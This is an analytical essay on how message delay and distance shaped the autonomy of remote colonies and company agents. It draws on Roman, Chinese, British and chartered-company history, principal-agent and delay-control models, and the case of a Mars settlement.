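# Why distance from a governing centre leads to autonomy in remote settlements, and what the historical record shows

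## What the claim says and how long messages took

Governments, trading companies and space agencies have all had to run places they could not reach quickly. Laakso (2007), in *Across the Oceans*, a history of overseas mail, puts the fastest news from Bombay to London in 1820 at 121 days. A British official in India who wrote home for instructions could therefore expect to wait most of a year for a reply, and by then the war or shortage he had written about might well be over. People in such places decided a great deal for themselves. One common explanation is the distance itself. Because news reaches the centre late and replies take still more time, the centre cannot decide everything, and people at the remote place make more of the decisions. Here, "centre" means whoever holds final authority over the remote place, whether a government, a company board or a mission control, and "autonomy"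 means the range of decisions that people at the remote place make without prior approval.

The explanation comes in three strengths, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the others.

- The weak claim: some decisions have to fall to people on the spot, because the centre's answer would come too late to matter.
- The middle claim: centres therefore grant wider powers to distant places than to near ones.
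- The strong claim: distant places end up independent.

The weak claim is close to arithmetic. A decision has to be local when the time in which action still helps is shorter than the round-trip delay, which runs from an event at the remote place to the arrival there of the centre's answer and includes the centre's own deliberation. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, writes down a condition of this kind for a space settlement that has lost an essential service. In simplified form:

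time to detect + time to isolate + time to restore < time until the stores run out

If the crew must also ask Earth for permission, the left-hand side also includes the round-trip delay. Turyshev's timescales are minutes for a pressure breach, hours or days for gas processing, months for replacing a crop, and years for renewing infrastructure. A radio signal takes up to 22 minutes each way between Earth and Mars, so a settlement there would have to handle the breach alone but could consult Earth many times about the crop. So the weak claim, though nearly certain, covers particular decisions and not the government of the settlement.

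A local decision can also be constrained by orders given in advance. Laakso reports that enemies engaged British packets (the ships that carried the government mail) at least 128 times between 1793 and 1815, and no captain under fire could ask London what to do. His orders were to run if possible, fight if not, and, when fighting failed, "sink the mails before you strike", that is, before lowering the flag to surrender. The captain judged which of these situations he was in, but his superiors had already decided what he should do in each.

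The middle claim needs more support, because a centre may respond to delay by tightening control. Wang, in *Logistics of Empire*, contrasts most Eurasian empires before the nineteenth century, which governed loosely, with many dynasties of imperial China, which used appointed officials to control minute details of local administration. The Ming dynasty (1368–1644) combined an unusually complex bureaucracy with a strong commitment to central rule, while other dynasties simplified the structure or allowed some territorial officials limited discretion. The Ming policy was expensive. Zhu Yuanzhang, the dynasty's founder, executed tens of thousands of officials and their associates in his campaign against corruption, and Wang judges that his approach failed. But the commitment to central rule outlived him, so slow messages alone do not lead a centre to grant wide powers.

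Contrary to the strong claim, message delay alone is a poor predictor of which colonies became independent. In 1820 the fastest news took 23 days to reach London from New York and 38 from Barbados. New York had already left the British empire, while Barbados stayed until 1966. One pair of colonies proves little, but it is enough to show that independence needs some cause besides delay.

### Principals, agents and kinds of autonomy

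Economists call the governing centre a principal, which delegates a task to an agent who acts on its behalf. An agency problem arises when the agent's aims differ from the principal's and the principal cannot fully observe what the agent does. Both conditions are necessary, because a crown has no need to watch a governor who shares its aims and can fairly easily catch a disloyal one who works nearby.

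*Agents of Empire*, Gailmard's study of English rule in America, treats the crown as principal and the colonisers as agents. Colonisers might prefer free trade with other nations, while the crown wanted all produce to go to England. They might encroach on territory and draw the crown into foreign disputes, or use their political power to enrich themselves at the expense of other colonists. The crown knew little about the colonies' economic potential or internal politics, especially at the start.

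Monitoring means finding out what an agent did, during or after the fact. Slow messages do not make it useless, since an audit that arrives a year late can still expose a thief and deter others. But a late audit cannot undo a treaty or a battle, so as delays grow, the centre loses the power to correct a decision well before it loses the power to punish the agent who made it.

A second distinction is between formal authority, which is the recognised right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over the outcome, whoever holds the right. Gailmard, who cites the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole for the distinction, finds that the crown's legal power over its established American colonies exceeded its political power. A charter or commission is therefore poor evidence of who ran a place, because it records the right to decide, and evidence of actual control has to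 come from other sources.

A centre may grant autonomy, as the English crown did in letters patent, royal documents that promised colonisers near-complete control of their internal affairs. It may also tolerate autonomy, letting an agent exceed his powers because stopping him would take too many resources. *Size and Dynastic Decline* (Sng 2011) describes something close to this in China under the Qing, the last imperial dynasty. In its model, an emperor who cannot keep his officials from extorting money keeps official taxes low so that the two burdens together do not provoke a revolt. People in the remote place may also take autonomy for themselves, as Galba, a governor in Spain, did in 68 CE when he turned against the emperor Nero and replaced him.

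These cases are easy to confuse because in all of them an observer would see someone on the spot making the decision. Only autonomy that the centre granted supports the middle claim. A centre that tolerates a governor's excesses may not have wanted to delegate anything, and its failure to restrain him is evidence about how difficult control was. A case can also move from one category to another over time. Gailmard's account of the English colonies largely describes autonomy that the crown granted early, for its own reasons, and later could not take back.

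### Four obstacles in one word

"Distance" covers message delay, the cost of sending inspectors or troops, poor knowledge of local conditions, and interests that diverge over time. These often occur together, but any of them can occur without the others.

*The shape of the Roman world* (Scheidel 2013) uses a computer model of travel by Roman roads, rivers and sea routes. In the model, couriers cover an average of 67 kilometres a day by road, while troops march 20 to 30. Word of a revolt could therefore reach Rome by land in less than half the time an army needed to march back. Moving freight by wagon cost about 52 times as much per kilometre as moving it by sea, so in summer goods from Britain could reach Rome more cheaply than goods from central Spain. Scheidel finds that travel time predicts the spread of Roman power much better than straight-line distance does. These results come from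 a simulated network with assumed speeds, but the gaps between the modes of transport are so wide that moderate errors would not close them.

Distance hinders inspection as it hinders troops. Wang uses the term "spatial friction" for the way distance multiplies the time, labour and materials needed for every method of holding officials to account. A rule that requires a supervisor to check each postman takes few resources within one city but a great many across an empire.

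Ignorance of local conditions is harder to fix. Climate, crops and incomes vary across a large country, so officials have to adapt central policy to each place. Sng points out that this flexibility makes dishonesty harder to detect, since the ruler cannot easily tell whether an official who departs from the rules is adjusting sensibly or stealing. Faster mail would not help much, because the reports would be just as ambiguous.

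How far settlers' interests diverge from the centre's depends at least as much on time as on distance. The first colonisers may share most of the centre's aims, but their successors own land, trade with neighbours and have positions to defend. Gailmard describes a large merchant-planter class that resisted the crown's later reforms. Faster messages might slow this process, or they might only let the centre learn of it earlier.

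How much of the centre's weakness comes from delay is open to dispute. Crooks and Parsons, in *Empires, Bureaucracy and the Paradox of Power*, name three limits on direct imperial rule: tiny numbers of officials, the problem of communications and, "most of all", the difficulty of ruling unwilling people. They add that attempts to rule more directly could alienate the local elites whose compliance the empire needed. On that view, a centre with instant messages would still have had to share power. The best evidence would come from cases in which one obstacle shrinks while the others stay the same. The arrival of a telegraph line is a good candidate, because it speeds up messages without speeding up troops.

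### How long messages took

Governing centres sometimes valued reliability more than speed in their post. Ramsay argues in *The speed of the Roman Imperial post* (1925) that the emperor Augustus created the service to centralise the administration, and that its main aim was for messages to arrive reliably within a predictable time. The Roman biographer Suetonius, whom Ramsay quotes, reports that Augustus first stationed young men at intervals along the roads and later switched to carriages, because a man who had travelled the whole way could also answer questions. Wang finds that Ming officials similarly often bypassed the relay stations and sent important documents with a single messenger, who was easier to hold responsible and in practice often arrived sooner.

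Record speeds are therefore a poor guide to ordinary ones. Duncan-Jones (1990), in *Communication-speed and contact by sea in the Roman empire*, describes a nine-day voyage from Puteoli, on the Bay of Naples, to Alexandria as exceptional. When Nero died in June 68, news of Galba's accession reached Alexandria within 27 days, and Duncan-Jones concludes that even urgent news usually travelled slowly to the overseas provinces. Travel time also depended on direction. Ancient World Magazine gives simulated times of about two weeks from Rome to Alexandria and at least 21 days for the return in July, against the summer winds.

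In China the delay depended heavily on how much the state would pay. News of the fall of Wuchang to the Taiping rebels in 1853 took eight days to travel roughly 1,000 kilometres to Beijing, according to Sng. Routine letters went on foot, and the Taiwan Review gives their times from Beijing as 23 days to Nanjing, 48 to Chengdu and 56 to Canton. An emperor could therefore learn of a lost city within days but wait weeks for routine news, including reports of small abuses that might lead to the next revolt.

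For the sea routes, Laakso reports figures from the historian Yrjö Kaukiainen, who measured how long news of ship arrivals in foreign ports took to reach London and appear in the shipping paper *Lloyd's List*. The figures are the shortest lags for news travelling towards London. Westbound crossings of the North Atlantic, against the prevailing winds, could take several weeks longer. Qatar Digital Library's *London to Basra in Twenty-Two Days* explains that the all-sea route to India, round the Cape of Good Hope, was the longest and safest. The 22-day transit in the title, made in 1814, was a remarkable feat.

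Radio signals travel through space at the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second, so a message takes at least the distance divided by that speed, known as the one-way light time.

| Route and means | Date | Delay | Counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome to Alexandria, news of a new emperor | 68 CE | within 27 days | one way | Duncan-Jones |
| Wuchang to Beijing, urgent news | 1853 | 8 days | one way | Sng |
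| Beijing to Shanghai, top-priority relay | Qing | 10 days | one way | Sng |
| Beijing to Canton, routine foot post | Qing | 56 days | one way | Taiwan Review |
| Falmouth (England) to Halifax (Nova Scotia), sail | 1816 | 25–41 days | one way | Laakso |
| Falmouth to New York and back, sail | 1817 | 75–122 days | letter and answer | Laakso |
| New York to London, sail, then steam | 1820; 1860 | 23; 10 days | one way, fastest | Laakso |
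| London to Basra | 1814 | 22 days | one way, exceptional | Qatar Digital Library |
| Bombay to London, sail, then steam | 1820; 1860 | 121; 25 days | one way, fastest | Laakso |
| Calcutta to London, sail, then steam | 1820; 1860 | 128; 35 days | one way, fastest | Laakso |
| London to New York; London to India, telegraph | from 1866; from 1870 | hours | one way | opening dates: Laakso |
| Earth to Moon, radio | any | 1.3 seconds | one way | distance ÷ speed of light |
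| Earth to Mars, radio | any | about 3–22 minutes | one way | distance ÷ speed of light |
| Earth to the nearest star, radio | any | about 4.2 years | one way | distance ÷ speed of light |

Doubling the one-way travel time usually understates the wait for an answer. In Laakso's list of packet sailings for 1817, a letter that left New York on 11 April would have reached Falmouth on 22 May, three days after the monthly packet had sailed for America. The next packet left on 16 June and arrived in New York on 12 August. The exchange took 123 days, including 25 when the mail was waiting for a ship. Officials in London could deliberate during those weeks without delaying the reply. If the reply had missed the June packet by even a day, it would have arrived on 30 August.

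War made the mail slower and less reliable. Of the fewer than 100 Falmouth packets in service between 1793 and 1815, 44 were total losses to the enemy, and thousands of letters never arrived. From 1803 ships had to cross the Atlantic in convoy, at the pace of the slowest vessel. A governor who heard nothing could not know whether officials in London were still considering his letter or it had been lost at sea.

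Message times on at least one important route barely changed during the eighteenth century. Packets between Jamaica and Falmouth averaged 42.8 days in 1702–1711 and 41.7 in 1795–1797. If colonial autonomy grew or shrank on such routes in that period, a change in message speed is unlikely to be the reason. Delays then fell steeply before the long-distance telegraph existed. By 1860, steamships and a railway across the isthmus of Suez had cut the fastest time from Bombay by almost four fifths, ten years before London had a direct telegraph connection to India. The telegraph therefore removed less of the delay than a comparison with the age of sail suggests.

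Mars is hard to place in this series because it is close to Earth by message delay but far by travel time. Messages would take less time to reach it than they took between London and New York in 1860, and an answer could arrive within the hour if mission control decided quickly. A ship carrying inspectors would take months to get there and could leave only when the planets were suitably placed, about every 26 months. A colony near the nearest star would be remote in both respects, with more than eight years between a question and its answer.

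## Models of who should decide when messages are slow

A long delay makes a centre's orders out of date, but if the centre lets someone on the spot decide, that person may want something different from what the centre wants. Economists and control engineers have both modelled this problem, and their models differ in how much it would help to speed up messages.

### Stale orders against divergent aims

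Suppose, as an invented example, that the right size for a colony's garrison drifts at random, with each day adding s² to the variance of the change. The centre's loss is the square of the gap between the actual garrison and the one it would choose if it knew current conditions. Its orders take effect D days after the events that prompted them, where D is the round-trip delay. At best, the garrison is therefore the size that was right D days earlier, and the expected loss is s²D.

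The governor sees conditions as they are, but he always wants a garrison larger by b than the centre would choose. Leaving the decision to him costs the centre b², however far away he is. The centre should therefore delegate when

s²D > b², or equivalently D > b²/s²

With s² = 1 and b = 5, the break-even delay is 25 days. On a sea route with a three-month round trip, the loss is about 90 under central orders and 25 under delegation, so the governor should decide. With a telegraph that brings an answer within a day, the loss under central orders is 1, so the centre should decide.

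Who should decide depends on the type of decision as well as the distance. The break-even delay falls to two and a half days if conditions in a frontier war shift ten times as fast, and rises to 250 days if the matter is land law and conditions shift at a tenth of the original rate. Disagreement, measured by b, matters even more because b is squared. With b = 10, the centre should leave the decision to the governor only when the delay exceeds 100 days. A centre that deeply distrusts its officials may therefore have good reason to keep control even when messages take three months to arrive, and the Ming emperors may have seen their officials this way.

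The example also assumes that conditions can drift without limit, but many do not. If harvests vary around a known average with a long-run variance of 20, the centre can order whatever suits an average year and lose only 20, however old its news. Delegating would lose it 25, so no distance would justify delegation.

### Trouble that grows while the message travels

Revolts and epidemics are harder to manage from afar than a drifting garrison requirement, because they feed on themselves. Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems by feedback, gives a limit for such cases. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, work through the simplest one. Trouble grows at rate a, and the response is proportional to the trouble as it stood T days earlier. No response of this kind can steady the trouble unless

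aT < 1

Trouble that doubles every week grows at about 0.099 a day, which limits the workable delay to about ten days. The response has to be stronger than the growth, or the trouble never shrinks. But because the response is based on an old level of trouble, it continues at full strength after the trouble has subsided, overshoots, and then swings back too far. Stronger responses fail at shorter delays. By Kunisch and Rodrigues's formula, a response twice as strong as the growth fails when the delay exceeds about six days, and near the ten-day limit only a response barely stronger than the growth would work.

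More sophisticated rules can tolerate longer delays, but only up to a limit. Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, proved that for trouble of this sort every linear rule that stays the same over time has a maximum tolerable delay. Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2018), in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation*, give the limit for a single source of exponential growth as 2/a, where a is the growth rate, or about 20 days for weekly doubling. This limit applies when one rule must handle every delay from zero up to the limit. Middleton and Miller note that rules that vary over time can tolerate longer delays.

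A centre that knows the delay can also forecast the situation on the day its new order will arrive, and write the order for that day. It bases the forecast on the latest report and the expected effect of orders already on their way. *Compensation of Input/Output Delays for Retarded Systems by Sequential Predictors* (2026) contrasts this kind of prediction with "memoryless" feedback, which ignores orders in transit and works only for limited delays.

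Forecasting has two weaknesses. One is that the centre must know roughly when its order will arrive. Lhachemi, Prieur and Shorten (2019), in *An LMI Condition for the Robustness of Constant-Delay Linear Predictor Feedback*, proved that predictors still work if the delay varies, provided it stays close enough to its expected value. This is one reason a ruler might prefer a reliable post to a fast one, as Augustus apparently did. The other weakness is that errors in the report grow along with the trouble. Trouble that doubles every week multiplies about 7,400 times in 90 days, so a 1 per cent error grows to 74 times the size of the original trouble.

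Standing orders avoid the message delay because the person who sees the trouble also acts on it. *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled* (Casella, 2020) shows why that can matter more than careful adjustment. Casella fitted a simple model to the first outbreaks in China, Italy, France and the United Kingdom. Test reports lagged by 9 to 12 days, governments needed another two to four days to decide and act, and cases were doubling every four to six days even after the first slowdown. To steer such an outbreak with a reasonable safety margin, a government would need a total delay of less than about a quarter of the doubling time, or little more than a day. With the same margin, the ten-day limit for weekly doubling shrinks to about a day and a half. Casella concedes that no theorem extends this limit to every policy.

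A drastic measure could still work if it was chosen beforehand and triggered early. The trigger had to be low, because active cases peaked at eight times the level at which the government acted in Italy, and at ten times that level in France. The packet captains' orders to run, fight or sink the mails also set out a few strong responses in advance. Such orders are of little use in an emergency that the centre did not foresee, and the person who judges which order applies may have his own aims.

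### Why a governor's letters may not be enough

So far we have assumed that the governor's reports are late but honest. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, studies the case where the better-informed party slants his reports to get his way. He finds that the principal should delegate unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

In the standard example, also used in *Authority, Communication, and Internal Markets* (Foerster and Habermacher, 2025), the right decision is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The governor knows the right decision and the centre does not, but the governor wants a figure higher by b. Losses are squared gaps, as before.

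If b = 0.1, the governor wants an order 0.1 higher than the centre would choose. If the centre believed exact figures, a governor who saw 0.3 would write 0.4 to get the order he wanted. The centre knows this, so it cannot take exact figures at face value. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that only coarse reports remain credible. In this case, the most the governor can credibly report is whether the figure is below or above 0.3. The centre then orders 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. A governor who sees exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both orders, so he gains nothing by lying. The centre's average loss is 0.031, about three times the 0.010 it would lose by letting him decide.

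The table repeats the calculation for other sizes of disagreement. The last column shows the case where the governor decides freely up to a ceiling of 1 − b. Foerster and Habermacher report that this is the best limit the centre can set when no money changes hands.

| Disagreement (b) | Centre decides after reading reports | Governor decides | Governor decides under a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
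| 0.20 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.27 | 0.083 | 0.073 | 0.047 |
| 0.40 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

Once b reaches 0.25, the letters carry no usable information, and the centre loses 0.083, the same as if it had never read them. Delegation works better than relying on letters whenever the letters are informative, and it remains the better choice until b is about 0.29. Above that, the centre does better to decide uninformed than to hand over full powers.

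In the drift example, the centre's only handicap is old news, so a telegraph removes the case for delegation. In Dessein's model, the centre often delegates even though messages are instantaneous, because a governor with his own aims can be just as vague by telegraph as by letter. Faster messages should therefore restore central control mainly where the centre can check the facts independently, or where the governor had little reason to mislead it.

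Dessein finds that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. A governor who expects a veto proposes what he thinks will pass, so his proposals reveal less about local conditions. The centre may also reject a sound proposal because it cannot see what justifies it. A ceiling, such as a commission to spend freely up to a fixed sum, works better because the centre sets it in advance and then leaves the governor alone below it. In the table, a ceiling still helps at b = 0.40, where full delegation would be a mistake. Dessein also finds that the principal should sometimes delegate to an intermediary, which in a colony might be a governor sent from the capital whose aims lie between the crown's and the settlers'.

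Foerster and Habermacher cite exceptions in work by Argenziano and colleagues and by Ivanov. In that work, keeping authority can be better than delegating it when the agent is himself imperfectly informed, as a newly arrived governor might well be.

Their own model adds payments, so an agent who badly wants to make a decision can compensate the principal for giving it up. The two then choose whichever arrangement is best for them jointly. In the simple version, they always choose delegation if both care equally about the decision. Delegation is also better at any delay in the drift example if the governor's losses count as much as the centre's. The example has a 25-day break-even only because it counts the centre's losses alone.

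### Power that nobody granted

In all these models the centre chooses to delegate, but power can also shift while the rules stay the same. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes a superior and a subordinate who each investigate a set of possible projects. Investigation takes effort and may fail. If the superior learns the facts, she imposes her own choice. If she learns nothing, she approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because his favourite project is still likely to be better for her than a blind guess. He then has real authority, meaning effective control over the decision, although she keeps the formal right to make it.

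The centre's ignorance can benefit it by making a governor work harder, since he has little reason to investigate when he expects to be overruled. Suppose, with invented figures, that the centre's favourite plan is worth 100 to it. In a nearby province, the centre learns the facts 50 per cent of the time and the governor 40 per cent. In a remote one, the centre learns them 10 per cent of the time and the governor, whose plans now usually stand, 72 per cent. If the governor's favourite plan is worth 90 to the centre on average, the centre can expect about 68 from either province. If it is worth only 60, the expected value falls from 62 in the nearby province to 49 in the remote one. Distance therefore hurts the centre much less when the governor broadly shares its aims.

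Aghion and Tirole examine overload, a condition common in empires. A superior with many subordinates learns less about each and approves more of what they propose. Aghion and Tirole find that a firm should take on somewhat more subordinates than a superior can comfortably supervise, because a busy superior can credibly promise not to interfere. A promise to take time off instead would not be credible, because she could return to work at any time.

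The other is urgency. In this version of the model, a project loses its value after a certain date, and checking the proposal delays its start. The superior spends less time checking as the date gets closer, and does not check at all if she trusts her subordinate enough. Slow messages should have a similar effect, since they use up time that the centre could have spent checking. Aghion and Tirole add that a subordinate whose project does not suit the superior may hold back his proposal to leave her less time to check it. She might treat the delay as a warning sign.

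In another model, the subordinate acts without approval, and the superior can stop him later only at some loss to herself. She therefore steps in only when the stakes are high. For a remote colony, delay would increase that loss, since the governor might already have built the fort or signed the treaty by the time the order arrived.

The paper argues that a superior should formally delegate decisions that matter little to her and a great deal to the subordinate, and those where she can trust him. She should keep decisions with large effects on the rest of the organisation. For an empire, this suggests leaving local roads to the colony and keeping foreign policy at the centre, even though foreign crises are often urgent.

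How often the centre overruled its agent in the historical record is an unreliable measure of the agent's real authority because, as Aghion and Tirole point out, subordinates do not propose what they expect the superior to refuse. If London never overruled a governor, he may have had real power, or he may have avoided proposals he expected London to reject.

### What changes when the assumptions change

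The drift example and Dessein's model each cover a single decision by an agent whose bias the centre knows. They include no learning from one decision to the next and no punishment afterwards.

Uncertainty about the agent's bias weakens the case for delegation. Suppose the centre thinks b is equally likely to be 1 or 9. The average is still 5, but the expected loss from delegating is 41 instead of 25, and the break-even delay rises from 25 days to 41. A bias that grows over generations also weakens the case. If the settlers' bias rises from b = 5 to b = 10, a centre 90 days away that was right to delegate at first should now take the decision back. By then the settlers may be strong enough to refuse, as the English crown found in America.

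Punishment has the opposite effect. If pay, bonds or a later inspection made the governor act as though b were 2.5, the break-even delay would fall from 25 days to about six. A centre with good checks on its agents may therefore delegate more power than one with none, even if its audits come too late to correct a decision.

Learning could favour either the centre or its agent. A centre that has governed a place for decades forecasts its needs better, so it loses less by relying on old news. The agent also learns, and he may learn how far he can disobey without being punished.

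In Dessein's model, the principal has to keep her promise to let the agent decide, even when she would like to reverse his decision. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a superior who deals with many agents over time can earn a reputation for stepping in only on important matters. A long delay may also make the promise easier to believe, because the centre could not reverse most decisions in time.

### Reluctance to delegate

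The models also assume that a centre will delegate whenever that serves its interests, but laboratory experiments suggest that people often do not. *Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents* (Dessein and Holden, 2021) summarises the evidence. In an experiment by Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), people in the role of principal delegated to agents significantly less often than they should have, even though delegation was clearly the better choice.

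People may prefer to keep control of a decision because they dislike uncertainty or fear regretting someone else's mistake. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) designed an experiment to rule out both explanations. They compared the sure sums that participants considered equal in value to two gambles, one in which they kept the decision and one in which they delegated it. On average, participants valued the right to decide at 17 per cent of the money at stake, over and above anything it earned them, and that value rose in proportion to the stakes. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) found that the average participant would give up 8 to 15 per cent of expected earnings to control his own payoff. Sloof and von Siemens (2018) suggest instead that people keep control because they overestimate how well they will do when they are in charge.

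These are small decisions by individuals, and a council or company board might behave differently. But participants in Bartling and colleagues' experiment valued control more when more money was at stake, so there is little reason to think the reluctance to delegate would disappear in larger decisions.

Dessein and Holden's model suggests that the problem of delegation is worst at the top of a hierarchy. A middle manager who delegates knows the decision goes to someone well informed. The person at the top knows that the middle manager may be ignorant too and may pass the decision down to someone whose aims are even further from her own. A king whose viceroy relied on local magistrates would face the same problem.

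In the drift example, any value the centre places on control itself adds to its loss from delegating. If it values deciding at 10, on the same scale as its other losses, it will not delegate until the delay reaches 35 days. For any settlement between 25 and 35 days away, it would keep issuing orders that were worse, even by its own standards, than the governor's decisions.

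## How centres kept distant agents in line: incentive models and trading company records

A centre may have good reason to refuse to delegate, because slow messages hide an agent's misconduct as well as the conditions he faces, and they delay any punishment. In 1878 Sir Bartle Frere, the British governor of the Cape, and another official, Sir Theophilus Shepstone, sent London false reports that the neighbouring Zulu kingdom was about to attack. According to Hill's *The Agency Problem of Empire*, the Zulu had shown no sign of hostility. The war that followed cost the British government £4.9 million, more than twice the value of the British goods that the Cape had imported in 1871. London recalled both men only after the Zulu had lost.

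This danger can reverse the middle claim. In the drift example, the governor's bias is the same at any distance. If weaker oversight lets him pursue his own aims further, the bias should grow with the delay. Suppose, again with invented figures, that b is one tenth of the delay in days and s² is 1. At 50 days, the centre loses 50 if it decides and 25 if the governor does. At 200 days, it loses 200 if it decides and 400 if he does. It should therefore delegate to places less than 100 days away and keep control of those farther away.

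The centre could instead delegate only to people it trusts, as merchants had long done by going into business with relatives. But Erikson and Bearman (2006), in *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade*, report that the directors of the English East India Company saw that it was too large to rely on family ties. If a centre has to employ strangers, the case for delegating depends on how quickly discipline weakens as messages take longer to arrive.

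### Dismissal as a fine

An employer who cannot easily jail or sue an agent overseas can still dismiss him, and dismissal hurts if the job pays more than he could earn elsewhere. Economists call such pay an efficiency wage. Hill treats the loss of the extra pay as a fine, F, and calculates its present value, meaning what the lost future payments are worth today:

F = B × [1 − (1 + i)⁻ⁿ] / i − B × [1 − (1 + i)⁻ˣ] / i

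B is the extra pay per year, i is the interest rate, and n is the number of years the agent could expect to serve if he behaved. The delay between the misconduct and the dismissal, in years, is x. The first term is the value of the extra pay over the whole career, and the second is the part the agent still collects before his dismissal arrives. (Hill's draft prints 1 − i, but the standard discount term is 1 + i.)

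If B is £500, i is 5 per cent and n is 10 years, the extra pay has a present value of about £3,861. When dismissal takes a year to arrive, the agent keeps £476 of that, so the fine is about £3,385. If faster messages cut the delay to about five weeks, he keeps only £49 and the fine rises to £3,812. The employer could then reduce B by about 11 per cent, to £444, and still impose the original fine.

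The length of the career makes a much larger difference:

| Expected career | Fine if dismissal takes a year | Fine if it takes five weeks | Extra pay needed for a £3,385 fine, with a year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | £3,385 | £3,812 | £500 |
| 5 years | £1,689 | £2,116 | £1,002 |
| 3 years | £885 | £1,313 | £1,911 |
| 2 years | £454 | £881 | £3,732 |

A year's delay does little to weaken the threat of dismissal for an agent with ten years ahead of him. It removes about half of the threat for an agent who expects to stay two years, and all of it for one with less than a year left.

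The chance of detection also matters more than the delay. A fine of £3,385 deters thefts of up to about £1,690 if the agent thinks he has a 50% chance of being caught, but only up to about £340 if he thinks the chance is 10%. Hill points out that faster messages do not by themselves make detection more likely. So where careers are long, delay alone weakens discipline too slowly to produce the reversal in the drift example, though short careers and poor detection could produce it.

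The threat of dismissal also fails against an agent who no longer needs the job. William Bolts, an East India Company employee in Bengal, made about £90,000 from private trade in six years. After the company deported him, he published an attack on its administration and set up rival trading posts under Austrian protection.

Hill tested the model on the salaries of British colonial governors from 1864 to 1910. Governors earned more on average than comparable officials in Britain, as the model predicts. Under the model, the extra pay should also have been highest where disease cut careers short, but Hill finds that posts with higher settler mortality paid somewhat less. Richer colonies may have been both healthier and able to pay more, in which case the salaries are weak evidence about discipline either way. Pay also did not reliably fall when a telegraph line reached a colony, and Hill concludes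 that London relied mainly on settlers' own assemblies to watch its governors.

### Salaries, oaths and bonds

Trading companies offer a better test of these incentives, because their owners could count much of what their agents were supposed to deliver. The Hudson's Bay Company, chartered in 1670, bought furs in northern Canada. The Royal African Company, chartered in 1672, held the English monopoly on trade with West Africa, including the trade in enslaved people. The English East India Company and its Dutch counterpart competed in Asia. All four employed merchants known as factors, who ran trading posts called factories.

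A Hudson's Bay Company trader could use the company's goods to buy the best pelts for himself, then send home poor ones he had bought cheaply on his own account. This was hard to detect from London, so the company paid high salaries to make dismissal more painful, Hill reports. *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies* (Carlos and Nicholas, 1990) states that the man in charge of the New Severn factory earned £50 a year in 1690. The company also shipped out claret, hock and sherry for its managers' tables. Lower-ranking employees usually started on a five-year contract, and the University of Aberdeen's *Joining Up* describes their wages as usually better than those available in Scotland.

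The Royal African Company also paid above the going rate, but disease killed so many of its agents that almost none renewed their two- or three-year contracts. By the calculation above, a company whose agents stay three years has to offer nearly four times as much extra pay as one whose agents stay ten. This may be why the Royal African Company relied more heavily on bonds.

A bond is a sum that someone forfeits if the agent misbehaves. Its value does not shrink as the agent nears the end of his contract, and at 5 per cent interest, a year's delay in collecting it reduces its present value by less than 5 per cent. Bonds should therefore work well over long distances. At the Royal African Company, guarantors, who were usually not the agent's relatives, publicly promised to pay if he cheated. The sum could reach ten times his annual salary.

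But a bond's effectiveness depends on the evidence of misconduct. The Hudson's Bay Company sometimes required forfeiture on suspicion alone, which avoids the need for proof but punishes some honest agents. The English East India Company required bonds from early on, and *Civil Service in India, Under The East India Company* reproduces the form its factors signed in January 1607, for 1,000 marks, or about £667. Erikson and Bearman judge that neither bonds nor oaths secured obedience there. They quote Edward Barlow, first mate of the *Delight* in 1682, who complained that the company demanded both. He wrote of how people had kept their oaths, "let their own consciences be the judge". Barlow later became a captain and private trader.

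*Covenant Servants*, a history of the Hudson's Bay Company's labour contracts, gives the version of the company's oath that each employee at York factory swore on Christmas Eve 1718. It bound him to defend the company at the risk of his life and not to trade with the local people unless his superior ordered it. An oath could also test whether a man would submit to the rules. In *The Master's Measure*, Broyles describes how William Bond, a captain in the 1680s, at first declined to swear that he would neither trade privately nor tolerate private trade by others. Bond was still within the company's reach, so he gave way when it threatened to discharge him at once.

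### Inspecting ships and choosing recruits

An agent who stole furs in Canada had to get them to a buyer. The Hudson's Bay Company inspected all cargo entering and leaving the bay and kept rigorous accounts. This kind of monitoring depends much less on fast messages than on stolen goods having few routes out.

Recruitment was a slower method of control. During the eighteenth century the company hired most of its labourers and tradesmen in the Orkney Islands, off northern Scotland. Hill sees this as an attempt to build a common culture among employees, and men from a small community might well have worried about their reputations at home. But Carlos and Nicholas note that wars with France gave the company other reasons to recruit there. Naval press gangs had made men scarce in London, and the northern route was safer than the Channel. The Orkney hiring is therefore weaker evidence of deliberate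 control than it first appears.

Carlos and Nicholas argue that the Hudson's Bay Company understood the problem of controlling distant managers and combined contracts, control systems and social ties to reduce it. They were replying to historians who had argued that chartered companies could not control their managers because messages took so long. Carlos and Nicholas then built a principal-agent model of the company in *Managing the Manager* (1993) and fitted it to the company's records. Their estimates indicate that misconduct was a potential problem but that the company had its managers under control. A manager who successfully hid his private furs would not appear in those records, so the result is probably better evidence of the strength of the incentives than of the amount of cheating. Even so, it is evidence against the idea that delay alone makes control impossible.

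The Royal African Company had a harder task after 1698, when Parliament opened its trade to any English merchant who paid a 10 per cent duty. Its factors could now deal secretly with many more people. From June 1700 the company's letters of instruction required slave-ship captains to watch the factors and report any who helped the newcomers. The captains were already sailing to the coast, so the company gained a second source of reports even though its mail travelled no faster.

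This did not stop James Phipps, a senior agent on the coast throughout the 1710s. *James Phipps of the Royal African Company* describes how he traded independently of the company in partnership with a colleague, William Baillie, while also trying to make money for his employer. Captains could also collude with factors, and a captain's report was useful only if he had no share in the profits.

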